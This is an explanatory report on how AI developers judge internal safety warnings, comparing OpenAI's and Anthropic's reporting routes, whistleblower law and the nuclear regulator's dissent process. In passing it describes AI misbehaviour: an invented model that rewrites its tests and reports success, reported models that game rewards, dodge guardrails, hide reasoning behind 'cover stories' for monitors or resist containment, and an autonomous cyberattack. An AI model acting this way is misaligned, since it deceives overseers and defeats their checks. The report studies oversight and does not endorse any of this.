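# How AI Labs Can Tell a Valid Internal Safety Warning from a Mistaken One

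## The two ways to mishandle a warning

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models, test them, and release the ones they judge safe enough. Most of this testing happens inside the company, so employees are usually best placed to notice a problem with a new model. A concern is an employee's claim that a model has, or may have, a harmful or unrecognised property, or that the company isn't testing or guarding it well enough. Someone has to decide whether to act on the claim, usually before anyone knows whether it is correct.

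Concerns differ a good deal in what lies behind them. Here are three invented ones:

- An engineer reads the logs of 200 coding tasks and finds four in which the model rewrote the test it had to pass and then reported success. This is an observed behaviour.
- A security specialist thinks the model could break into well-defended networks if it had better tools than it had in the company's evaluation (a standardised test of what a model can do or how it behaves). Nobody has seen it do so. This is a suspected capability.
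- An analyst notices that the company tried out its safeguards only in English, although the launch covers forty countries. This is a gap in testing.

The engineer has records that a colleague can reread, while the specialist has a guess about an experiment nobody has run. The analyst can be right about the gap even if the safeguards turn out to work in every language.

Who decides depends on the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. These arrangements may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy on catastrophic risk,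 which it has revised many times since the first version (Anthropic, 2023). A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI.

Whatever reporting channels a company has, a concern reaches the people who decide how to handle it only if somebody passes it up. A team lead who reads a worried message and doesn't pass it on has also decided how to handle it.

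### The two errors

The company can mishandle a warning by setting aside a correct concern or by acting on an incorrect one.

| | The concern is correct | The concern is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| The company acts on it | Warning heeded: the company fixes or holds back a model that needed it | False alarm: the company delays or restricts a model that never had the problem |
| The company sets it aside | False dismissal: the model goes ahead with the problem in it | Sound dismissal: the model goes ahead, and the problem was never there |

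Acting on a warning means doing something that affects the model, such as placing a hold. A hold is a temporary, reversible stop on a launch, a training run or internal use. Investigating a concern doesn't count as acting on it. If it did, every test that found no problem would count as a false alarm, and companies would have a reason not to test. Spreading an incorrect warning also counts as a false alarm, because a claim that spreads through a company or into the press can do damage before management decides anything.

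A company can eliminate either error if it accepts enough of the other. If it holds every launch that worries anyone, it will never dismiss a correct warning, and it will probably never launch anything either. If it ignores everybody, it will never act on an incorrect one. Between these extremes, and with the evidence fixed, moving the bar for action only trades one kind of error for the other. Better evidence is the one thing that reduces both, so a lot depends on what the company does between the moment an employee speaks up and the moment somebody decides. (Where the bar should sit is a matter of what each error costs, and a two-day hold is a much smaller thing than abandoning a model.)

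### Justified and correct are different things

Suppose the engineer with the four suspicious logs raises the alarm, and a week later a colleague discovers that a faulty logging tool had mixed up two sets of records. The model never touched the tests. The warning was incorrect, but the engineer was right to give it, because four records like that are a good reason to investigate. Now suppose another employee announces that the model is plotting against the company because of one odd reply to a joke, and months later unrelated testing catches the model deceiving its users. That warning was correct by luck, and the company would be making a mistake if it reorganised its reviews around this employee's hunches.

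An employee raises a concern in good faith if they reasonably believe it. Good faith matters to how the company should treat the employee, but it has no bearing on whether the concern is correct.

The people who decide can also have good reasons and still be wrong, or be right only by luck. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model named Astra because, as Axios reported, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework. At that level the framework requires safeguards even while a model is in development. On 1 September, after more evaluations, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each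 step. The suspicion was correct, but the slowdown would have been just as reasonable if the later evaluations had shown otherwise, because in August nobody could tell whether Astra had reached the threshold.

It seems right, then, to judge a process on the evidence available at the time rather than on how things turned out. That evidence should include whatever the company could have found out with reasonable effort before the decision was due. Otherwise, a company could escape blame by deliberately not looking. If two days of work with better tools would have confirmed or ruled out the security specialist's suspicion, and nobody did the work, the company can't use a lack of evidence as an excuse.

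Outcomes are still informative, though much more so in bulk than one at a time. If reviewers give each of fifty concerns a one-in-ten chance of being correct, about five should turn out to be correct. A single one proving correct therefore isn't a sign of a bad process. If twenty do, the reviewers are far too dismissive.

### Why past cases mislead

People who argue about warnings tend to cite famous cases, and in most of these an institution ignored a warning and disaster followed. Such cases are a very poor sample of warnings in general.

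Some made-up numbers show how poor. Say that employees across an industry raise 1,000 concerns, of which 50 are correct. Journalists and historians retell 40 of the correct ones, because a disaster or a near miss made them interesting, and only 10 of the 950 incorrect ones. Someone who reads all 50 stories will find that the dissenter was right in 80% of them. The base rate, meaning the share of all concerns that turn out to be correct, is 5%. More generally, if $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the chance that people remember a correct concern and $w$ the chance that they remember an incorrect one, then the share of remembered concerns that were correct is

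$$\frac{br}{br + (1-b)w}$$

As $w$ falls towards zero, this approaches 1, however small $b$ is. The real base rate at an AI developer could be much higher than 5%, but we can't estimate it from famous cases, because they leave out nearly all of the incorrect warnings. This is survivorship bias, since the cases people remember differ systematically from the rest.

Correct warnings also become hard to recognise when somebody heeds them. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 over concerns raised by its own researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It gave up on its tasks less easily than before, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against the danger of the model doing things nobody had authorised.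 The warning seems to have worked, but a model that stays in the laboratory can't cause the harm its critics predicted in public use, so outsiders can't easily tell a heeded warning from a false alarm. A company can also dismiss a correct concern and get lucky because nothing ever triggers the flaw, and then everyone remembers the dismissal as sound.

Hindsight distorts the cases that do survive. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure war of 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate how likely each of several outcomes had been. Those he told that a particular outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than those who didn't know the result, and they rated the facts that pointed to it as more relevant. Asking people to answer as though they didn't know the outcome did little to remove the effect.

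After an accident, investigators already know which flaw mattered, and they work backwards to the memo that named it. The manager who received that memo may have had thirty others, each about a different flaw and written with the same confidence. To judge the manager fairly, the investigators would have to read all thirty-one memos without knowing which flaw led to the accident.

### A live case: the Axios report of November 2026

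On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published warnings whose outcome is still unknown. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and that these models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

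The sources gave technical reasons for their warning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with rewards for passing tests, also makes capable models better at cheating for the reward, including by getting around safety guardrails. Researchers have long monitored models by reading the step-by-step reasoning they write out before acting, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or produce a "cover story" for whoever is checking. Some employees also fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

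Some of the insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others doubt it and want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Mills also describes a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when doing so is costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for a recent model to allow more security work. Neither spokesperson disputed that employees have these doubts, but their replies don't settle whether the doubts are correct.

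Some leaders at AI labs share their employees' worries about the pace of development. Anthropic's alignment lead had already written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for industry-wide limits on AI development. (The proposal would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.) Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay arguing for a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI can be built safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop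 if it came to believe otherwise. An employee who worries about speed therefore agrees with some senior leaders, while one who thinks Anthropic should stop training altogether dissents from the judgement of the people responsible for that decision.

The claims about capability hold up fairly well to outside checking. Mills points to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians outside the company can check the proof line by line without access to the model.

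Outsiders can also confirm that containment has failed at least once. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). OpenAI has since conceded part of the employees' point. It concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now monitors every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). These measures appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published six days before the Axios report. They may be the "new safety requirements" the spokesperson meant, though Mills's account of the reply doesn't identify them.

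The claim about hidden reasoning is much harder to assess, because only the companies have the logs that contain the evidence. Outsiders also don't know how many employees share the doubts, or how many of those have run the relevant tests themselves. "More than two dozen" is a count of sources, and some of the people who described the debates to Axios work outside the two companies. Frightened employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones do. The headline's description of the models as "too powerful to ever release" is stronger than the view of those insiders who expect a fix.

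Even the companies' actions are hard to establish from outside. After Amodei's essay, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a hold on training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), more specifically described a delay to pretraining of at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the episode is weak evidence about what executives would do if acting on a safety concern would lower the share price.

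Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns. Giving outsiders access is a partial remedy. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who Amodei says have employee-like access. They could in principle examine the claims that newspaper readers have to take on trust.

If one of these models causes a catastrophe in 2027, people will remember the Axios report as the warning that everyone should have heeded, and if the companies release the models and nothing happens, people will remember it as a panic or forget it. Neither verdict would be fair to the people deciding in November 2026. The insiders disagree with one another, so some are likely to look right whatever happens, and it will be easy afterwards to call their reasoning obvious.

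When an AI developer decides whether to act on a concern, it should record what evidence it has, what more it could find out, and why it is or isn't acting. It should keep records of incorrect concerns as well as correct ones, because it needs both to estimate how often concerns raised internally turn out to be correct.

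## How AI developers receive and route concerns today

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for handling staff concerns. OpenAI published its rules first, in October 2024, a few months after insiders complained that its non-disclosure agreements appeared to make them ask permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to block such reports. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the October 2024 policy was quite general and gave little detail on how the company would protect people who used it. The policy has since grown from three pages to thirteen in the version dated 12 January 2026.

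### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It sets very different routes for misconduct and for AI safety concerns.

Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. Employees can report it to their manager, to HR, to the Legal or Compliance teams, or through the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and which OpenAI (2026) has run around the clock since April 2024. After that, the company follows a fixed sequence:

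1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. A report that is too vague may go no further.
3. An investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator, or the team in charge, tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy, and agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager.
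5. The company tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter. Barring extenuating circumstances, it also gives an update within 30 days of the report.

For some kinds of case, including retaliation, the company may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

At OpenAI, an AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include unsafe model behaviour, risks from new capabilities, weak safeguards, and gaps in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). This definition would cover the concerns of the engineer with four suspicious logs, the security specialist with a hunch about hacking and the analyst who noticed the English-only tests.

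OpenAI prefers that employees first raise safety concerns in ordinary conversations in research, product and launch meetings, because judging a concern takes a lot of context. Managers who hear of an issue in these conversations must escalate it promptly. Employees who are uncomfortable raising an issue this way, or who think it needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

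Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. They must determine whether the right people made the decision, or are making it now, and whether those people had "sufficient information". If so, the review can end there. Otherwise Compliance can escalate the issue to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. The two-day and 30-day deadlines appear only in the policy's misconduct section. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has finished, and warns that the result won't always fully satisfy the employee.

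The border between the two routes is a bit odd. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Suppose an employee finds that a team skipped an evaluation that the framework requires. If the team did so on purpose, the employee can expect an investigation, with documents, interviews and an update within 30 days. If the team forgot, the report seems to belong on the safety route, with no investigation and no deadline. The model is equally untested in both cases, and the employee usually can't know whether the team skipped the evaluation on purpose.

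### Reviewing the decision or reviewing the claim

OpenAI's safety route examines how the company made a decision. Compliance can complete that review without anybody finding out whether the concern is correct.

This kind of review can still catch many mistakes. If the people approving a launch wrongly believe that the safeguards were tested in every launch language, a review of the analyst's concern should reveal the error and let them reconsider. It should also catch a product manager who waived a safeguard when that decision belonged to the Safety Advisory Group. Such mistakes seem likely in any large company where information passes through many people, and they are easy to correct because Compliance only has to find out who knew what.

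Suppose the Safety Advisory Group reads the engineer's four logs, discusses them for an hour, and concludes that the model misunderstood its instructions, when in fact the model cheats whenever it expects nobody to reread its work. A review that checks only whether the right people saw the records will find no problem, and the mistaken dismissal will stand. It may even become harder to overturn, because the file will show that two groups looked at the concern, although only the Safety Advisory Group considered the model's behavior.

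How much the test misses depends on what "sufficient" means, which OpenAI doesn't define. On a narrow reading, decision makers have sufficient information once they have seen everything relevant that the company already knows. The review of the security specialist's suspicion would then end as soon as the leadership had heard of it, because nobody has run the experiment and there are no results to pass on. On a broader reading, decision makers also need what the company could find out with reasonable effort, so the reviewers would have to ask for a test with better tools. They would then come close to reviewing the claim as well as the decision, at least where a feasible test exists. Even the broader reading doesn't help with the engineer's logs if the group has all the evidence and misreads it.

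If the subject-matter experts belong to the team that made the decision, they will probably find that the team had enough information, since they thought so at the time.

There are decent arguments for OpenAI's approach:

- Compliance officers can't rerun an evaluation, and most of the people who can have already been part of the discussion.
- A formal investigation looks for somebody who broke a rule. Using one to settle an honest disagreement would put colleagues under suspicion for a judgement call.
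- If anyone who lost an argument could have the whole question reopened, the company would spend much of its time arguing about decisions it had already made with care.

OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues acted with good intent, reasoned soundly and debated the matter properly. If so, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That seems right, but careful people with good intentions will still misjudge some models.

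How much process review can help depends mainly on why companies dismiss correct concerns. As an invented example, suppose decision makers dismissed 20 correct concerns, 12 because the evidence never reached them and 8 because they misread it. A perfect process review could correct at most 12 of these dismissals, and probably fewer, because the decision makers might misread some of the new evidence too. If the split were 18 to 2, process review would be nearly all a company needs. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would let outsiders estimate the real split.

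When a company closes a file because the right people were involved, the file contains no finding about the model. If the company later counts that file as an incorrect concern, it will underestimate how often concerns are valid, and reviewers who rely on the estimate will dismiss too many later concerns.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies, has compared the policy with its recommendations on the 2024 version. AIWI's preliminary assessment, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), finds that OpenAI has significantly or partially addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that a revision was already underway, so these numbers don't measure AIWI's influence. AIWI welcomed the separate category for safety concerns and the bigger role for Compliance, since Legal's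 first duty is to protect the company. It also credited OpenAI with the new deadlines but didn't mention that they appear only under misconduct.

AIWI lists the remaining gaps as including the lack of an appeal route and of performance data, such as how many reports arrive and what happens to them. It found no way for a dissatisfied employee to take a concern directly to the board's committee. The lack of an appeal is more serious for safety concerns than for misconduct, because reviewing the process doesn't answer an employee who thinks well-informed people are wrong. AIWI could assess only the document, and it accepts that OpenAI may do some of these things in practice.

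### Anthropic's route for broken rules

In December 2025, Anthropic published its first reporting policy, which covered only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how reports went through an outside company's anonymous reporting tool to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's own behaviour. Unpublished internal policies covered other kinds of misconduct.

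In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a version that has more reporting channels, and made it public in March. The new version also lets employees ask informally about a possible violation, separately from a formal report. That could help someone like the analyst, who knows that nobody tested the safeguards outside English but may not know whether the RSP requires such testing. Asking a question is a smaller step than making an accusation, and the answer may settle the matter.

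Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the main commitments about formal reports. Staff can report anonymously or by name, and they can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic commits to investigate promptly, to take corrective action if it finds that the violation happened, and to document both the report and its findings. The policy sets no deadline more specific than "promptly".

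The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including the ones Anthropic didn't substantiate. If it heard only about substantiated reports, it couldn't tell a company with few problems from one that rejects every report. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it notifies the board promptly and may also notify the public.

Anthropic therefore investigates whether a claim is true, which OpenAI's safety route doesn't require, but only if the claim is that the company broke its policy. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the RSO make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment". If they approve an assessment that is honest and properly prepared but wrong, they have complied with the policy, and an employee who points out the error hasn't reported a violation. The same limit applies to the outside review that Anthropic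 commissions about once a year, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

### When nobody has broken a rule

Most of the examples in this report so far involve no broken rule. For example, the engineer's logs show a model cheating on tests, but the company may have followed all its procedures.

Anthropic describes three main channels for employees to report safety concerns: an emergency alerting system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for sharing concerns and suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous line for possible RSP violations. If a concern about a model involves neither an emergency nor a broken rule, it would most naturally go to the forum. Anthropic's public description of the forum mentions no reviewer, deadline or closing step, so outsiders can't tell what question anyone has to answer about a concern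 raised there.

Whether a reporting channel fits also depends on the subject of the concern. The RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic assesses cyber offence under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The RSP line would therefore be a poor fit for a security specialist at Anthropic who suspected that a model could break into well-defended networks, however serious the suspicion.

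As far as the published documents go, the three invented concerns would travel roughly as follows.

| Concern | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's four logs | AI safety route: do the right people know about the logs? | General forum, unless the logs also point to a breach of the RSP |
| The specialist's suspicion about hacking | AI safety route: do the right people know enough about what the model could do with better tools? | General forum, since the RSP's thresholds leave out cyber offence |
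| The analyst's gap in language testing | AI safety route, or misconduct if somebody knowingly broke a testing rule | Informal inquiry, followed by the RSP line if the gap breaches the policy and the forum if it doesn't |

Anthropic has another route that deals more directly with the substance of concerns. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of its models and the company's reasons for going ahead. While drafting it, Anthropic asks for internal feedback, particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the RSO receive that feedback with the report before they approve it, and afterwards share both with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An engineer who thinks the report understates cheating can object in writing, and the objection should reach the trustees together with the report.

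This is probably the best provision in either company's rules for an employee who believes that well-informed colleagues are mistaken. But Anthropic doesn't commit to answering each objection, and the two people who receive the feedback first also make the decision. A concern about next week's launch also can't wait for a report that is four months away. Anthropic publishes separate analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model, but it sets out the feedback procedure only for the Risk Reports.

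When Anthropic commissions a full external review of a Risk Report, the outside reviewers assess its reasoning and publish any disagreements with its key claims. The RSP requires such a review only if the report covers models above a certain capability threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one at any time. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

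### Other developers

Outsiders know much less about the rest of the industry. In January 2026, AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. A month earlier, it had listed those three and the French developer Mistral as having published nothing or only fragments. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also found no public whistleblower policy at the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's code of ethics directs employees to report violations of laws, the code and related company policies to a compliance officer, but it does not clearly cover concerns about a model that involve no such violation.

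Microsoft wasn't among the six companies AIWI counted. Its 2025 framework for frontier models refers employees to the company's existing channels for reporting concerns, which they can use anonymously. The framework doesn't describe a separate review like OpenAI's for safety concerns.

Outsiders cannot check what question reviewers answer under an unpublished policy, though the policy may be good and the employees who need it can presumably read it. Publication also has little bearing on whether people speak up. For instance, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that Google DeepMind staff in London object to legally binding limits on what they may say.

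### What the law adds

California has the most specific rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It obliges large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel. As AIWI summarises the other duties, the developer must:

- update the reporter every month during an investigation
- report on whistleblowing activity to its officers and directors every quarter
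- notify employees of their rights every year
- have a separate escalation process for cases that involve senior leadership

AIWI found no explicit commitment to any of these four in OpenAI's policy, though OpenAI may well carry them out anyway. It's unclear how the monthly updates would work for an AI safety concern, since OpenAI says it isn't conducting a formal investigation. Anthropic's RSP includes the quarterly updates to the board but sets no schedule for informing the person who raised the concern.

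SB 53 protects only "covered employees", meaning those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The analyst who noticed the English-only tests might not be covered if their job is to plan launches. AIWI commends OpenAI for not restricting its anonymous line to covered employees.

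The law also sets a high threshold for danger. It protects reports that a developer has violated the act, and reports of catastrophic risk, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarises as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The security specialist could perhaps show a risk of that size, but the engineer almost certainly couldn't with four logs, even if they were the first sign of something much worse.

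In the European Union, the main law is the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. As Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, the AI Act also provides for whistleblower protection. It does this by extending the directive to breaches of the act. The directive gives companies seven days to acknowledge an internal report and up to three months after that to provide feedback.

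OpenAI sets out its obligations under the directive in an appendix to its policy. Protection extends to former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, among others, and covers good-faith reports even when it's uncertain how the law applies. OpenAI may not reveal a whistleblower's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. People who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, for example if they have already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

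The United States has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers at private companies. Most federal protections cover particular types of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and they generally don't cover AI safety warnings. Even when a federal law applies, it may not protect someone who raises a concern only inside the company. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

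The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would change this by protecting employees who warn of a threat to the public or to national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was "substantial and specific", and they could report it internally or externally. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A draft of the broader Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They are campaigners (Koch is one of AIWI's leaders), but their central point seems correct, because an employee can have good evidence that a model is dangerous before any law forbids building it.

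Company rules also affect where a concern can go outside the company. OpenAI lets employees report to government bodies without telling it first, but its confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. The outside authorities on its list are public bodies, so the list doesn't clearly cover a journalist or an independent evaluator. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. Anthropic commits in the RSP that non-disparagement clauses won't prevent current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

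These laws and proposals mainly cover who may report a concern, to whom, and what the company owes the reporter. They leave the company to determine whether the concern is correct. An AI developer shouldn't treat a closed case as a finding about the model unless someone has examined the claim itself. Its records should show separately whether someone examined the claim and whether the right people were informed.

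## Whether people speak up, and what formal dissent channels achieve

A company's records only cover concerns that somebody raised. The engineer with four suspicious logs might move on to other work without telling anyone, and the company would then have no record of the concern.

People may keep quiet because they expect to suffer for speaking up, because they expect it to change nothing, or because they have signed a contract that forbids it. Fear and futility reinforce each other. As a rough model, an employee speaks up if

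$$pB > c$$

where $p$ is the chance they give themselves of changing the decision, $B$ is how much they care about changing it, and $c$ is what they expect it to cost them. Suppose the engineer puts $B$ at 100. If they think a warning has a 20% chance of working, they'll accept any cost below 20. At 2%, a few awkward weeks with their manager may be enough to keep them quiet. A company that never punishes anybody can therefore still have silent employees, if it has a reputation for ignoring them. (Some people speak up out of duty whatever the odds, so the model doesn't fit everyone.)

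### Contracts

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in Vox that month, reported that people who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who refused, said his equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

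OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and Altman said he hadn't known about the provision. The company then dropped the terms and released former employees from them. But a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. This threat applied to former employees, who no longer have a manager to fear and might otherwise have been the most willing to talk.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

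- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through people's vested equity
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff can discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

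Companies have made the most progress on the first two, through OpenAI's reversal, Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement clauses and the anonymous channels that California now requires. The fourth remains mostly unmet. Unlike non-disparagement terms, confidentiality terms forbid revealing secrets even when no criticism is involved. OpenAI still enforces them, as in its disputed dismissal of three safety researchers. Companies have good reasons to protect some secrets, such as the details of their security, but an employee may be unable to show outsiders that a model is dangerous without revealing confidential test results.

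### Non-concurrence and the DPO

Lifting restrictions on speaking up doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has had a formal process for getting managers to listen to technical disagreement since around 1976. It apparently created the process because some staff had begun raising technical concerns in public, according to the NRC's *Internal Safety Culture Task Force Final Report Appendices*. Staff can use it without accusing anyone of breaking a rule, so it is more relevant to AI safety concerns than a fraud hotline would be.

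The NRC expects employees to talk to their supervisor first, and its open-door policy lets them request a meeting with any manager, up to the commissioners. If talking fails, the formal route depends on whether the agency has already settled its position.

While a document is still a draft, an employee who helped write or review it can file a formal objection called a non-concurrence. Managers normally evaluate the objection before they sign the document, but under the rules in force in 2018 they could sign before finishing the evaluation if they had a "compelling reason".

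Once the agency has an established position, an employee can challenge it with a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). The NRC (2023) set out roughly these steps:

1. The Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme, assigns the DPO to a senior manager, usually the head of an office or region.
2. That manager and the Office of Enforcement set up a review panel of employees who know the subject, in coordination with the filer.
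3. The panel examines the issue and sends its conclusions and recommendations to the manager.
4. The manager decides, explains the decision to the filer, and sets dates for any follow-up work. The target for reaching a decision was 135 business days.
5. A dissatisfied filer can appeal to the executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The target for an appeal was 77 business days.

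A DPO panel considers whether the filer is right, and the filer can appeal. OpenAI doesn't promise either for concerns raised through its safety route. But the full DPO process could take ten months even if everyone met their targets, which is too long for a company launching a model next week.

The quality of a panel's review depends on its members. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) describes a former employee's complaint that one panel member had to check his own calculations. At the time, management chose two of the three panellists, and the chair picked the third from a list the filer proposed.

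Even a good panel can only recommend what to do. In a dispute over backup generators at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, the panel agreed with much of the filer's criticism, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*. NRC staff had let Palo Verde keep running during a long generator outage after refusing a similar request from another plant, Cook, and had cited the same guidance for both decisions. The panel found no discernible difference between the two requests, but a manager still had to decide how to respond.

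### The 2026 reform

In March 2026, under pressure from Congress and the White House to work faster, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion (DPO) to between 11 and 21 business days. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that non-concurrences, which used to take 59 business days, now have a target of 11 to 15. Two pilot cases averaged 7.5 days, but both were non-concurrences, so they are weak evidence of whether a DPO panel can work that fast.

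Some of the time savings should have no downside, because reviewers used to handle these cases on top of their normal jobs and will now work on nothing else until they finish. The agency will also check whether it has already addressed an issue before reviewing it again. That seems sensible if the earlier review was thorough, but if that review was mistaken, the check could keep blocking the same correct objection.

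The NRC has also introduced a screening tool that ranks each case by its importance to safety, so that the most important ones get more resources. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an outside group, supported the basic idea, recommending that the NRC keep scaling its responses to safety significance. But the screener has to rank each case before anyone has examined it in depth. A filer who thinks the agency has underestimated a danger is often disputing that ranking, and if the screener shares the agency's view, the objection will get only a quick review. An AI developer that screened concerns this way would have the same problem with the security specialist's suspicion, which looks minor to anyone who trusts the original evaluation.

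### How often dissent changes the outcome

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) filed 28 differing professional opinions (DPOs) between 2004 and late 2014, or two to three a year, and the agency issued 24 DPO decisions (NRC, 2014). By 2026, staff were using its two formal dissent channels about ten times a year or less. The agency makes thousands of decisions a year.

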